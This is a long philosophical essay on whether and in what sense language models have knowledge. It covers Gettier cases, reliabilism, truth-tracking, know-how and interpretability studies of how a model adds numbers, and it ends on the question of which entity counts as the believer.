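Most later work starts from an analysis with three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) sets out. Someone knows that p if and only if:

1. p is true;
2. they believe that p;
3. they are justified in believing that p.

The justification requirement excludes lucky guesses. If William flips a coin and confidently believes, for no reason, that it will land tails, he doesn't know this even if it does. A belief is justified when the evidence supports it and the person holds it because of that evidence. Suppose Ingrid ignores excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous, then decides that it is dangerous because a black cat crosses the street. Her belief isn't justified, because it doesn't rest on the good evidence she has. A person doesn't need to have argued for a belief to be justified in holding it.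 Hardly anyone could give an argument that five plus five is ten, but they still know it.

If the prompt includes a guidebook page about Koraku-en, the page is an obvious candidate for the model's evidence, and researchers can test whether the model's confidence responds to it. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports such tests. The models were confident and accurate when they received true evidence, but responded inconsistently to conflicting evidence. Irrelevant evidence lowered their confidence and accuracy, although it should have made no difference.

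The evidence is harder to find when a model answers from its weights. Training adjusted the weights using many pages, and the model usually has no record of which ones or whether they deserved trust. People are often in the same position, since few of us remember where we learned that Paris is the capital of France. Internalists hold that justification depends only on what is within the believer, so they need something in the model that supports the belief without a record of its source. Thalmann (2026), in *Do Artificial Neural Networks Know?*, suggests calibrated confidence backed by local checks of the evidence. (A model is calibrated if, for example, about 80 per cent of the claims it gives 80 per cent confidence are true.) Externalists also count facts about how the belief was formed, even if the believer has no access to them.

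### Gettier and the stopped clock

In 1963 the American philosopher Edmund Gettier described people whose beliefs are true and justified but don't seem to count as knowledge. In one example, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He has no idea where Brown is, but he picks a city at random and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones is actually driving a rented car, and Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is justified, but it is true only by coincidence.

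An older case, from Bertrand Russell, is closer to the situation of a language model. Someone looks at a stopped clock just when it happens to show the right time. Suppose that Koraku-en opened at eight when people wrote the pages in a model's training data, changed to nine last year and went back to eight this spring. A model answering from memory gives eight. That answer is correct and based on good sources, but the model would have given it last year too, when it was wrong. The problem comes from using fixed weights to answer questions about things that change, so it doesn't arise for the garden's location.

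One proposal for excluding these cases is to require that the belief not rest on a false step, such as Smith's belief about the Ford. But James, sitting in a park, sees a robot dog that looks exactly like a real one and believes that there is a dog in the field. There is a real dog there, hidden from his view. James seems to have inferred nothing, so the requirement doesn't appear to exclude his belief, yet he doesn't know that there is a dog in the field. In 1994 the philosopher Linda Zagzebski gave a general recipe for such counterexamples, which works against any extra condition that a false belief could also meet. It starts with a justified false belief that meets the condition, then changes the story so that the belief is true by luck.

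The recipe also works against sets of tests for models. Suppose an auditor says that a model knows a fact if its answer is true, stays the same in every paraphrase and comes with a sensible explanation. Suppose also that every reference book gives the wrong area for a garden's pond because of an old misprint, and the model has learned the wrong figure. Then gardeners happen to enlarge the pond to exactly that size. The model now passes every test without knowing how big the pond is. Few auditors need to worry about a case this contrived, but outdated facts that happen to be right again are common enough to matter.

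### Reliability

Reliabilists require the belief to come from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. This requirement suits language models because a model can meet it without any inner grasp of reasons, and a developer can measure how often the model is right. The philosopher Fred Dretske liked the idea partly because it allows animals to have knowledge.

The measurement depends on which process we have in mind. *Reliabilism and Relativism* calls this the generality problem, because any particular episode of forming a belief is an instance of many types of process. A model's answer "Okayama" may be about geography, Japanese gardens and places that share a name with somewhere else, all at once. If the model is right 97 per cent of the time in geography, 85 per cent about Japanese gardens and 55 per cent about shared names, it is unclear which figure we should use to judge whether the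 answer came from a reliable process. *Reliabilism and Relativism* proposes that the context settles which type is relevant. An auditor can apply this by stating the type in advance, just as she had to state a range of prompts on the dispositional account. But another auditor could state a different type and reach the opposite verdict on the same answer.

A reliable process can also produce a true belief by luck. Suppose Henry is driving through a county where, unknown to him, nearly every barn is a painted front. He looks at the only real one and believes it is a barn. His eyesight is reliable and the barn itself caused his belief, but many philosophers deny that he knows. Spam websites could put a model in the same position. Suppose ninety-nine out of a hundred pages about little-known gardens give made-up locations, and the model happens to learn about one garden from the only accurate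 page. Its belief is true and comes from a generally reliable process, but it could easily have been false.

### Tracking the truth

Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, which is an abridged chapter of his 1981 book, drops justification and asks how a belief would vary with the facts. Besides true belief, he requires:

- sensitivity: if p weren't true, S wouldn't believe that p;
- adherence, as later writers call it: if p were true, S would believe that p.

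We assess both by considering situations close to the actual one. If the lord who built Koraku-en had put it in another city, guidebooks would have placed it there and the model would have learned that instead. So the model's belief about the location is sensitive, thanks to the people who wrote the guidebooks. Its belief that the garden is open today is not sensitive, because a model answering from memory would still believe this if a storm had closed the garden this morning.

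Adherence matters too, because a true belief may be too easily lost to count as knowledge. In a case that Nozick takes from Gilbert Harman, newspapers correctly report that a dictator has died, and then all of them falsely deny it. One person misses the denials and still believes the original report. He would have stopped believing it if he had seen them, so he doesn't know. A model that gives up "Okayama" whenever a user objects is in a similar position, provided it really changes its belief and isn't just humouring the user. Users often object, so the model could easily lose the belief.

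The conditions should be limited to what someone would have believed by the same method. Suppose a grandmother sees that her grandson is well. If he had been ill, the family would have lied to spare her, and she would still have believed he was well. She plainly knows he is well, so the relevant question is what she would have believed by looking at him. For a model, this means separating recall from search. A model that looks up today's notices can know that the garden is open, even though its memory of the opening hours remains as insensitive as before.

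Most philosophers now reject sensitivity because of what it implies about far-fetched possibilities. George knows that he has hands. But if he were the handless victim of a deceiving demon, he would still believe that he wasn't. The sensitivity condition therefore implies that he knows he has hands but doesn't know that he isn't such a victim, which is odd.

Many prefer a condition called safety, which requires the belief to be true in all nearby situations where the person holds it. Taken literally, this makes even a lucky guess about a garden's location safe, because the garden is in the same place in all those situations. Defenders therefore often ask whether the same method could easily have led to a false answer. If a model gives "Okayama" a probability of 0.9 and "Tokyo" 0.1, and we treat its randomly sampled answer as its belief, the same method produces a false belief one time in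 ten. The theory leaves "nearby" vague, so it doesn't settle whether that possibility of error is near enough to rule out knowledge.

### How a correction could reach the model

In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) uses "truth-tracking" more loosely than Nozick does, to mean whatever regularly helps a system get things right, and asks how an error could be found and repaired. People correct maps, laboratory reports and encyclopedias by checking them against the things they describe. A model trained on the corrected versions inherits some of the benefit, which Reynolds calls derivative answerability. Live answerability requires a current way for a new discrepancy to affect the output, and the weights provide none once training has ended.

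What a model inherits depends on the standard the writers used to correct their texts. Propagandists also revise, but to persuade or to follow the party line. A model trained on a lot of propaganda may learn patterns that have little to do with the facts as thoroughly as it learns chemistry. This affects reliability as well as tracking, because agreement among many pages is weak evidence if the same pressure shaped them all.

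Reynolds compares two possible sources of the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". A calibrated instrument may have produced it, with logs and standards that would expose an error, or a model may have produced it because such numbers are common in laboratory reports. The sentence means the same in both cases and may be true in both. Search, code execution and instruments can connect a model to current facts, but only if they carry the right information. An out-of-date search index is little better than the model's weights. Asking the model the same question several times isn't an independent check, because its answers can all share one error.

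When developers train a model on arithmetic using a program that checks its answers, errors lead to corrections, but only during training and only for what the program covers. If a user corrects a model in a chat, the correction normally ends with that chat. Reynolds therefore attributes the capacity for correction to the model, tools and reviewers together. Thalmann likewise concludes that competence belongs mainly to the practice of training, validating and correcting the network.

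### Skill, and knowledge without an analysis

Virtue epistemologists hold that a belief is knowledge only if it is true because of the believer's ability. The philosopher Ernest Sosa compares a belief to an archer's shot. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits the target because of the skill. If one gust blows a skilful shot off course and another blows it back, the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt. Sosa identifies knowledge with apt belief. He accepts that Henry, who saw the real barn with good eyes, therefore knows in a basic sense that it is a barn.

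On this view we should ask why a model gave the right answer. If a question mentions that Koraku-en stands beside Okayama Castle, the model can answer "Okayama" by repeating a word from the prompt. That shows some skill at reading, but not that the model had learned where the garden is. Research on a model's internal mechanisms could help show whether it recalled the fact or made a good guess. Zagzebski asks for more than skill, because she thinks knowledge arises from intellectual virtues that aim at truth. It is doubtful that a model aims at truth in this sense. Training on people's ratings can produce a model that is very good at something else, predicting what raters will approve of.

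The British philosopher Timothy Williamson responds to the failure of so many analyses of knowledge by treating knowing as a basic mental state that no combination of other conditions adds up to. *The Variability of Knows* (Wright, 2017) calls this view primitivism. Williamson still accepts that whoever knows something has a true, justified and safe belief. He also holds that a person's evidence consists of exactly what they know. On this view, a model would need to have this basic state to know something, and its true beliefs would count as evidence for further conclusions only if they were already knowledge. The view gives an auditor no procedure for checking this, and Williamson himself says that we may have to decide whether someone knows something before we can tell whether their belief is safe.

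### Five definitions and a platypus

In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) turned five philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions for language models. They tried out the conditions by checking whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, knows that platypuses are mammals.

| Basis of the definition | What the model must do | Does it know that platypuses are mammals? |
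|---|---|---|
| True belief | Be confident of p, which is true, and of all that follows from it, and believe nothing that implies its denial | No |
| Justification | Be confident of p, which is true, and have a source or reasoning for it | Yes |
| Knowledge as basic | Have p in its "knowledge bank" | Yes, if being able to state p is enough |
| Virtue | Be confident of p, which is true, from a cause "motivated only by truthfulness" | Not tested |
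| Correct predictions | Probably be right about p and about relevant things that follow from it | Yes |

The model answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs. It also answered that mammals do not lay eggs. The two answers about eggs imply that platypuses aren't mammals, so the model failed the true-belief definition. When Fierro and colleagues asked it to explain step by step, it described the features that platypuses share with other mammals, which was enough for justification. It met the predictive definition because "mammals do not lay eggs" is right most of the time.

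The model's answer is not a clear failure. People also answer "no" when asked whether mammals lay eggs, meaning that mammals generally don't. The model's longer explanation included the statement that monotremes, such as platypuses, are mammals that lay eggs. Under a definition of knowledge that requires belief in everything that follows from p, no human would know anything.

The formal versions also differ from the views of the philosophers they are credited to. Fierro and colleagues attribute the definition of knowledge as justified true belief to Nozick, and say that Gettier challenged "Nozick's definition". Nozick published his account 18 years after Gettier's paper. It has no justification condition, and it uses sensitivity to rule out a version of Gettier's Ford case. A formal version of Nozick's view would have tested how a model's belief changes when the facts change.

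Fierro and colleagues represent Williamson less accurately. They attribute to him a relativist view on which truth depends on the agent, and their definition lets a model know anything in its knowledge bank, true or false. Williamson holds that only truths can be known, and describes knowledge as the most general mental state with this restriction. The knowledge bank is closer to Fodor's belief box than to knowledge in Williamson's sense. The Williamson paper they cite, *Knowledge, context, and the agent's point of view*, is about contextualism and relativism, and opens by describing contextualism as a tamed form of relativism.

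Their virtue condition does not require that virtue produce the success. They retell Zagzebski's story of a conscientious judge who convicts a man on fabricated evidence, after which someone secretly swaps the prisoner for the real killer, so the judge sentences the right man by accident. Her belief that the man before her is guilty is true and properly motivated, so it meets their definition, even though they tell the story as a case where virtue did not produce the success.

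### What philosophers and computer scientists said

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. They recruited volunteers through mailing lists and contacts, so the results describe these respondents, not philosophers or computer scientists in general.

| Question | Philosophers: yes | Philosophers: no | Computer scientists: yes | Computer scientists: no |
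|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do language models have knowledge now? | 11% | 54% | 34% | 31% |
| Could they have knowledge in theory? | 24% | 33% | 55% | 21% |

The remaining respondents were undecided, found the question too unclear or gave some other answer. Most people in both groups accepted that non-human entities can know things, so the philosophers' doubts were mainly about language models. The question about "now" was asked in 2024, so the answers reflect opinions about older systems that few people still use. The answers to the question about theory should become outdated more slowly.

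Respondents also rated informal versions of the five definitions, using a story in which a scientist proves that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*. Agreement was highest for the virtue version, at 62 per cent of philosophers and 57 per cent of computer scientists. The groups divided over knowledge as true belief, which 49 per cent of philosophers rejected and 52 per cent of computer scientists accepted. This may explain part of their disagreement about models, since true belief is the easiest thing to find in a model. The survey didn't mention that the formal version of this definition required believing everything that follows. Knowledge as basic was rejected by 84 per cent of philosophers, but the definition they were given wasn't Williamson's, so they were not rejecting his theory.

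### Instrumental knowledge

We might change the concept of knowledge instead of asking whether models meet the conditions for the ordinary kind. Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, argue that language models challenge our assumptions about what knowledge is. They credit language models with "instrumental knowledge", which they define by a set of abilities. They contrast this with the "worldly" knowledge of people, who reason with structured models of how things work. A language model that does a task well has picked up the structure of the task. That structure may reflect causes and objects in the world, so instrumental knowledge could come to include some worldly knowledge.

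Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don't know anything*, reject both parts of this proposal. They think a language model is a tool, like a map or an abacus, and that the knowledge belongs to the people who make and use it. In their words, "The map does not know the way home." They also deny that prediction could ever amount to causal understanding. Someone who watches coloured lights on a wall go green, yellow, red may predict the next colour without knowing that a traffic light outside is making them, or what would stop them. They object to the name "instrumental" too, because psychologists use it for what people and animals learn from the effects of their own actions.

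The traffic-light example shows that prediction doesn't guarantee understanding, but prediction might still sometimes bring it. Predicting text about traffic lights also differs from predicting three colours, because the text describes what happens when a bulb fails or someone cuts the power. And a coding agent that changes a file, sees a test fail and tries something else is responding to the effects of its action. Goddu and colleagues would answer that it didn't act, because only the people using it have tasks. Their argument then depends on models not being agents, which the comparison with a map already assumes.

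Evidence that language models contain models of the world blurs the contrast between instrumental and worldly knowledge. The network trained on Othello moves had an internal board that affected its next move, and Llama-2 had something like a map. Reynolds accepts the Othello result but expects such world models to be strongest where the text fully records the state of things and training penalises errors about it, and weaker where success depends on local conditions or fresh measurements that no text contains. Othello is a strong case because the moves determine the board. So a language model may have worldly knowledge of some subjects and only instrumental knowledge of others, and an inventory would have to distinguish the two.

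### Which purposes call for knowledge?

To turn a list of a model's beliefs into a list of its knowledge, an auditor would have to check that each entry is true and rule out that the model got it right by luck. The auditor could check the entry for Koraku-en in an atlas, but ruling out luck would require information about the training data or tests of the model on similar facts. Entries about opening hours would stop being knowledge when the hours changed, even if the model stayed the same. Where nobody knows the right answer, the auditor could record what the model believes but not whether it knows.

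Some philosophers think knowledge also depends on what is at stake. In a pair of cases from Jason Stanley, Hannah remembers that her bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. When nothing depends on it, she says she knows the bank will be open this Saturday. When she must pay in a cheque by then to cover a bill, she says she doesn't know, though her evidence is the same. Stanley's view that stakes affect knowledge itself is controversial. If he is right, a model could know a drug dose for the purposes of a quiz but not for a prescription, and a list of what it knows would also have to record what the information is for.

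The hospital has reason to want knowledge rather than just true belief, because it needs the model to be right about the next dose as well as the last. The philosopher Edward Craig suggested that we have the concept of knowledge in order to pick out reliable informants, which is what the hospital needs the model to be.

For someone worried about dangerous or private information, a model's true beliefs matter even if they are unjustified. Suppose Eugene's friends are secretly organising a party for him, and one of them wonders whether he knows. We would naturally say "yes" even if he has only guessed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers recognise a "lightweight" sense of knowing for such cases, which requires only true belief. A model might have picked up a step in making a nerve agent from a novelist who made it up and happened to be right. The model would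 have no more justification than William had about his coin, but the step would still work for anyone who followed it. The same goes for a home address that a model has correctly worked out from a rumour.

These cases may not even require belief. A model that writes the correct step into a thriller has still given it to the reader, even if the model doesn't treat it as true outside the story. The auditor can therefore ignore justification and perhaps belief, but not truth, because a wrong step would not produce a nerve agent. Someone has to find out whether the step works, and a list of steps that chemists had confirmed would itself be dangerous to publish.

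## Is a model's skill a kind of knowledge that can be stated as facts?

Someone can memorise a manual on pruning pines and still ruin a tree. They may be missing another fact, or something other than knowledge of facts. If skills are knowledge of facts, an inventory of what a model knows could in principle cover what it can do. Otherwise, the inventory needs a second part for skills, and it isn't obvious what the entries in that part would look like.

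### Ryle's regress

Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, argued that skill is different in kind from knowledge of facts. This fits his view that even belief is a matter of dispositions. He thought you could not make a stupid player clever just by telling him truths, however many. His most famous argument is a regress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives several versions, and a simple one goes like this, with Ann adding 36 and 59.

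1. Suppose that nobody can do anything intelligently without first considering a proposition about how to do it. Before adding, Ann considers "start with the last digits".
2. Considering a proposition is also something people do intelligently or stupidly. Ann might have picked a rule for multiplying.
3. So before she considers "start with the last digits", she must consider a second proposition, about which rule to pick.
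4. She can do that intelligently or stupidly too, so she needs a third proposition, then a fourth, and she never gets round to adding.

People do add, so the supposition is false. Ryle concluded that we can't define know-how in terms of knowledge-that.

Ryle adapted a second regress from Lewis Carroll. A student understands the premises of an argument and its conclusion, but can't see that the conclusion follows. His teacher gives him another premise: if the first premises are true, so is the conclusion. He accepts it but still can't see that the conclusion follows. More premises won't help, because he lacks the ability to draw the inference.

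The same problem arises when a language model combines two facts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used circuit tracing to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The model also used a shortcut that skipped Texas. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model output "Sacramento". A list containing "Dallas is in Texas" and "Austin is the capital of Texas" would leave out whatever combined the two facts. If we added an entry for how to combine them, something would have to apply that entry too.

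A network must be able to do some things without following instructions. A prompt can explain how to do long addition, but the network must be able to follow the explanation. Further instructions can't supply all of that ability, because the network would have to be able to follow those too.

### Knowing that this is a way to do it

In 2001 the philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived intellectualism, the view that Ryle had attacked. It treats know-how as a kind of knowledge-that. Its defenders answer the regress by denying that we must consider a fact before we use it. In a later paper, *Skill*, Stanley and Williamson quote an example from Carl Ginet. When Ginet leaves a room, he automatically uses his knowledge that turning the knob and pushing will open the door.

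Ryle's defenders can reply that even if Ginet doesn't have to think about the fact, he must still know how to use it. Stanley answers that Ryle would then need to know how to use his know-how, so his own view also leads to a regress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* responds that whatever mental state intellectualists propose, we can still ask whether the person who has it grasps its content properly. Both sides need some state that guides action without requiring further knowledge of how to use it. The regress shows that intelligence can't consist entirely in consulting facts, but the state that guides action could still be knowledge of a fact.

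Which fact would it be? Bzdak (2008), in *On Amnesia and Knowing-How*, quotes Stanley and Williamson's answer. Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if and only if there is some relevant way w such that:

- Hannah knows that w is a way for her to ride a bicycle; and
- she has this thought "under a practical mode of presentation", which means roughly that she grasps it in the manner of someone who could act on it.

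Part of the case for treating skill as knowledge of facts is grammatical. "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper" is true if Mary knows a fact that answers the question "Where can I find one?" It would be odd if "Mary knows how to make pasta" worked quite differently. She needn't know every answer, since one recipe is enough. Critics point out that speakers of French, Italian and Russian can say that someone knows how to do something without using a word for "how", so English grammar may not be a good guide.

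The words "for her" matter when we apply the account to language models. "Knows how to prune a pine" can mean knowing how one prunes a pine, or how to do it oneself. A model that only handles text could know how one prunes a pine and teach a gardener to do it, but there is no way for it to prune one. The philosopher Edward Craig identified know-how with the ability to teach others, so on his view such a model would know how to prune a pine. Adding numbers is a fairer test because a model can do it itself.

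### Swimmers, light bulbs and cigarettes

Suppose a swimming instructor points at someone in the pool and tells a beginner, "You could swim that way too." The beginner believes her, and she is right. He now knows that this is a way for him to swim, but he might drown if he jumped in.

Stanley replies that the instructor's remark is true only of what the beginner could do after training, whereas know-how requires knowing what he could do in his present state. But a skilled swimmer, Mary, could forget how to swim without any change to her body. If she then watched a recording of herself swimming the day before, she would learn that this is how she can swim in her present state, yet she would still drown. This makes it hard for intellectualists to drop the second condition, the practical mode of presentation.

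In another case, Charlie learns to change a light bulb from *The Idiot's Guide to Everyday Jobs*. The instructions he reads are correct, but the disgruntled author filled the rest of the book with misleading ones. His belief about the method is true by luck, so on most accounts he doesn't know that it is a way to change a bulb. The philosopher Yuri Cath thinks Charlie still knows how to change one. Intuitions vary, and a 2019 experiment found mixed results. If Cath is right, an auditor testing whether a model knows how to do something doesn't have to rule out this kind of luck, such as the model having learned a good method from an unreliable website.

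Ability alone isn't enough for know-how either. Susie wants to annoy Joe and thinks smoking will do it. Joe doesn't mind smoke, but he can't stand the way she absent-mindedly taps the packet whenever she smokes. She reliably annoys him without knowing how to. Nearly everyone in the debate agrees, and a natural explanation is that she can't annoy him intentionally. Reliable success on a test may therefore show that a model can do something without showing that it knows how.

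### Practical representation and a wider notion of belief

Critics suspect that "grasping a fact in a practical manner" just means having the know-how that intellectualists were supposed to explain. In *Practical Senses*, Carlotta Pavese tries to explain the phrase without presupposing know-how, by comparing this kind of grasp to the meaning of a computer program. A program breaks a task into operations that the machine can perform without further instructions, so two machines with different basic operations may need different programs for the same task.

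Pavese illustrates this in *Practical Representation* with four electronic keyboards. On the first, someone plays a four-note tune by pressing four keys. The second also has a button that plays two of the notes, the third has one that plays three, and the fourth has one that plays the whole tune. All four produce the same sounds, using different commands. Practice similarly combines a person's sequence of movements into one command, a process called chunking. On Pavese's view, representing a task practically means representing it through commands that one can already carry out. The beginner at the pool has no such commands for swimming, and Mary no longer has them after her memory loss.

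Robert Stalnaker suggests that the trouble lies in the usual picture of knowledge-that, which treats facts as information that does nothing until its owner puts it into words. Baseball players, for example, catch a ball by moving their eyes ahead of it, though they believe that they watch it the whole way. They would deny that looking ahead is a way to catch the ball. But they are disposed to act in ways that would get them the catch if that were true, and on Stalnaker's definition this is enough to count as believing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, intellectualism about know-how may work best when combined with a less intellectual view of belief.

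### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also traced what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it completes "36+59=". They found two main paths, which run in parallel.

1. One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" lead to a feature for a sum near 92.
2. The other works out the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5, much as a person recalls that 6 + 9 is 15.
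3. The two results combine. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the answer.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the sum again in this conversation and found the same features as before, with no sign of carrying. They explain that the model learned to describe addition from explanations in its training text, while its method of adding emerged as training adjusted the weights to produce correct sums.

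Someone who agrees with Ryle will say that the model knows how to add without knowing any fact about how it does so. It gave the right sum, but its only explanation of its method was wrong.

Intellectualists have two replies. The simpler one is that the model knows carrying is a way to add, and can presumably use it when it writes a sum out, so it was mistaken only about which way it had just used. But this knowledge didn't produce the 95, so it can't be what the skill consisted in. Anyone who relied on it to predict the model's errors would also be misled, because forgetting to carry causes mistakes only in sums with a carry, while a rough estimate can be too far out in any sum.

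The other reply is that the model knows a fact about the method it used but can't put it into words. Philosophers have long distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing how to explain it, and Stalnaker's definition allows for beliefs that the believer would deny. But our only reason to attribute the belief "estimating and finding the last digit is a way to add" would be that the model adds that way, and by the same reasoning a pocket calculator would know facts about binary arithmetic. We would learn nothing new about the skill by calling it knowledge of a fact.

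Pavese's account is more definite, because we can look for the commands. The path from "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" to "ends in 5" looks a lot like one of her basic operations. But Pavese warns that a thing can carry information about something without representing it, as tree rings do with a tree's age. She also grants that we can explain how a keyboard works without saying that its keys represent anything. The features Lindsey and colleagues describe represent numbers and parts of numbers. Nothing in their diagram stands for the method as a whole, so the network seems to carry out the method without representing it as a way to add.

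That conclusion is based on partial evidence, since Lindsey and colleagues say circuit tracing gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

Other networks add differently. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (2023) describes earlier work by Nanda and colleagues on a network that did "clock" addition by turning the numbers into rotations around a circle. On a dial with ten hours, for example, 5 + 7 gives 2. If know-how is knowledge of some way to do a task, two models with the same score on addition could know different things.

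### Where the skill came from

Some evidence suggests that skills and facts depend on separate systems in people. After brain surgery in the 1950s, a patient known as HM could no longer form memories of new facts or events. He still got better, over ten trials, at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror. Intellectualists point out that someone had to tell him the task every time, so he still needed to know some facts to do it.

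In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for a comparable difference in what two Cohere models had learned from. They asked each model 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions, which involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line or a simple equation. For each answer, they ranked 5 million documents from the training data by influence, which is roughly how much the answer's probability would have changed if the document had counted for slightly more in training. Measuring this exactly would mean retraining the model without each document, so they approximated it.

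The documents that influenced answers to factual questions differed from one question to the next. For reasoning questions, a document that influenced one answer usually had a similar influence on other answers of the same type, in three of the four combinations of model and task. Ruis and colleagues then searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer itself. They found it for 55 per cent of factual questions with the smaller model and 30 per cent with the larger one, but almost never for reasoning questions. For questions about slopes, the top 100 documents often included a formula or code for calculating one.

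This is good evidence that the models hadn't simply memorised answers to such problems. The study examined only a small sample of the training data, but the answers to some reasoning questions did appear in that sample without being influential. The finding is weaker evidence for Ryle. A page that gives the formula for a slope states a fact, and an intellectualist can say that many pages taught the model one fact about how to find slopes. The study also covered only simple mathematics and found shared influence only within each type of problem.

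Later, researchers trained models on text that states no facts about the world. They generate this text, called procedural data, by running simple algorithms. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that particular kinds of procedural data improve particular reasoning abilities. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that training briefly on procedural data before the usual training helps models learn language, code and mathematics, and adds something that ordinary text does not supply. The models can't have gained this benefit by reading statements of fact. An intellectualist could still hold that they learned facts about handling symbols from examples, as a child might learn the rules of a game by watching.

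In a list of what a model knows, one general procedure can replace an endless series of answers. If we could include an entry for addition, we wouldn't need one for every sum.

### How many skills are there?

But it isn't clear that addition is one entry. There are 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and we could count each as a separate ability, group them by last digits, or count them all as one ability. Nothing about the task itself determines how finely we should divide it.

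Counting mechanisms, as Pavese's account suggests, gives a different total. The feature that handled 6 + 9 also became active when Claude 3.5 Haiku read tables of costs and astronomical measurements, and it helped to date academic papers. The first volume of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1960, so volume 36 dates from 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. A teacher would count adding and dating journals as two tasks, but they share this mechanism. If knowing how to add requires adding intentionally, it is also unclear whether the model knows how to add in the journal case. Like Susie with her cigarettes, it may only have been trying to do something else.

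It is also hard to decide how to group mechanisms. The generality problem, which made it hard to say which process produced a belief, also makes it hard to say which "way" of doing something a person knows. In people, at least, practice changes the basic operations through chunking, so a list of mechanisms might need revising after further training.

We also can't assume that a model with two skills can use them together, and a hundred skills make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. To complete "(4 + 5) * 3 ==", for example, a model has to work out 9 without giving it as the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku did this. Its features for 4 + 5 pushed it towards answering "9", but other features, which responded to the form of the expression, led it to multiply before answering. A model without those other features might fail even if it could add and multiply well.

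Finally, skill comes in degrees, whereas many philosophers think someone either knows a fact or doesn't. Ryle thought this difference separated knowing how from knowing facts. Pavese replies in *Know-How and Gradability* that a person can know part of the answer to "How do you do it?", or know a better answer than someone else. Whoever is right, a list entry for a skill needs a score, and the score depends on the test. If a model gets each column of a sum right 99 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will get about 90 per cent of ten-column sums right but only about 37 per cent of hundred-column sums.

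| Test | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 20-digit numbers, one attempt | 82% |
| 100-digit numbers, one attempt | 37% |
| 100-digit numbers, ten attempts, with a program that picks out a correct answer | 99% |
| 100-digit numbers, with a calculator | Close to 100% |

The weights are the same in every row. Real scores can also change in this way, as Gong and colleagues found with small Llama models when they changed only the test prompt.

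Millière and Buckner borrow a distinction from cognitive science between performance, which is how well a system does on a test, and competence, which is the underlying capacity. A system can fail for reasons unrelated to the capacity, or succeed because the test questions were in its training data. The distinction helps when we can tell which features of the test are incidental. A pianist without a piano still knows how to play, so the missing piano doesn't count against her. It is less clear whether a calculator is like the piano or like a second musician who plays the difficult parts. That depends on whether we want to know what the network can do alone or what people could do with it, and an entry about the skill must include the test setup to answer either question.

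### A list of facts and a list of abilities

If intellectualism is true, every skill is knowledge of some fact, so a complete list of the facts a model knows would mention all of its skills, but we couldn't tell from the list which skills the model had. The sentence "that is a way for you to swim" would appear on both the list for a beginner who knows this but can't swim and the list for a champion. We would have to mark which facts the model grasped practically, and the obvious way to find out is to test whether it can do the task. On Pavese's account, we could instead write out each method in the model's own basic operations, but the result would be closer to a program than to a list of facts, and nobody can yet write one for more than a few tasks.

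Stanley and Williamson now say that a skill is a disposition to acquire knowledge as it is needed, which creates a further difficulty. A good player knows what to do about a shot she has never faced, but only once she sees it coming. A list made beforehand could not include that fact, even though her skill is a readiness to learn it.

If intellectualism is false, a list of the facts a model knows leaves out its skills, and we need a second list for those. An entry might be "adds 100-digit numbers correctly 37 per cent of the time, in one attempt and without tools". Such entries are facts about the model that the model itself need not know. They describe abilities like those Yildirim and Paul use to define instrumental knowledge, and people on either side of the debate could accept them as true.

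Whether a list of a model's facts or a list of its skills matters more depends on who will do the work. A trained chemist who asks a model for a missing step in a synthesis needs only the fact, because she already has the skill. If a company lets a model run laboratory equipment by itself, a list of the facts it knows may not show whether it could carry out the synthesis, however harmless or alarming the list looks.

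## Who is the believer: the weights, the conversation or the character?

A physics student asks a language model whether a moving clock runs slow, and the model correctly answers yes. A playwright tells the same model to speak as a physicist of 1890, fifteen years before Einstein published special relativity. When asked about the clock, it answers that time passes at the same rate for everyone, and that light travels through the ether, a substance then thought to fill space. Both answers come from the same weights. If only one of them expresses a belief, we need to say why the other doesn't. If both do, they seem to belong to different believers.

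### Weights, conversations and characters

Chalmers rejects the obvious candidate for the believer, the weights, which are what people usually mean by "the model". According to Beckmann and Butlin's *Where is the Mind?* (2026), he objects that a model in this sense is an abstract function, that it doesn't change during a conversation, and that its behaviour varies too much between contexts to fit any one description. The hardware is no better a candidate, because a conversation may move from a server in New York to one in Texas between turns, and one chip may handle many conversations at once.

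The remaining candidate is the conversation. A virtual instance is the model as it runs in a single conversation, whatever hardware it uses. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares it to a shopping cart on a website, which we can use reliably although no single machine holds it. Companies sometimes switch models mid-conversation, for example to one that reasons longer. Chalmers therefore prefers the thread, the series of virtual instances that carry on the conversation in turn.

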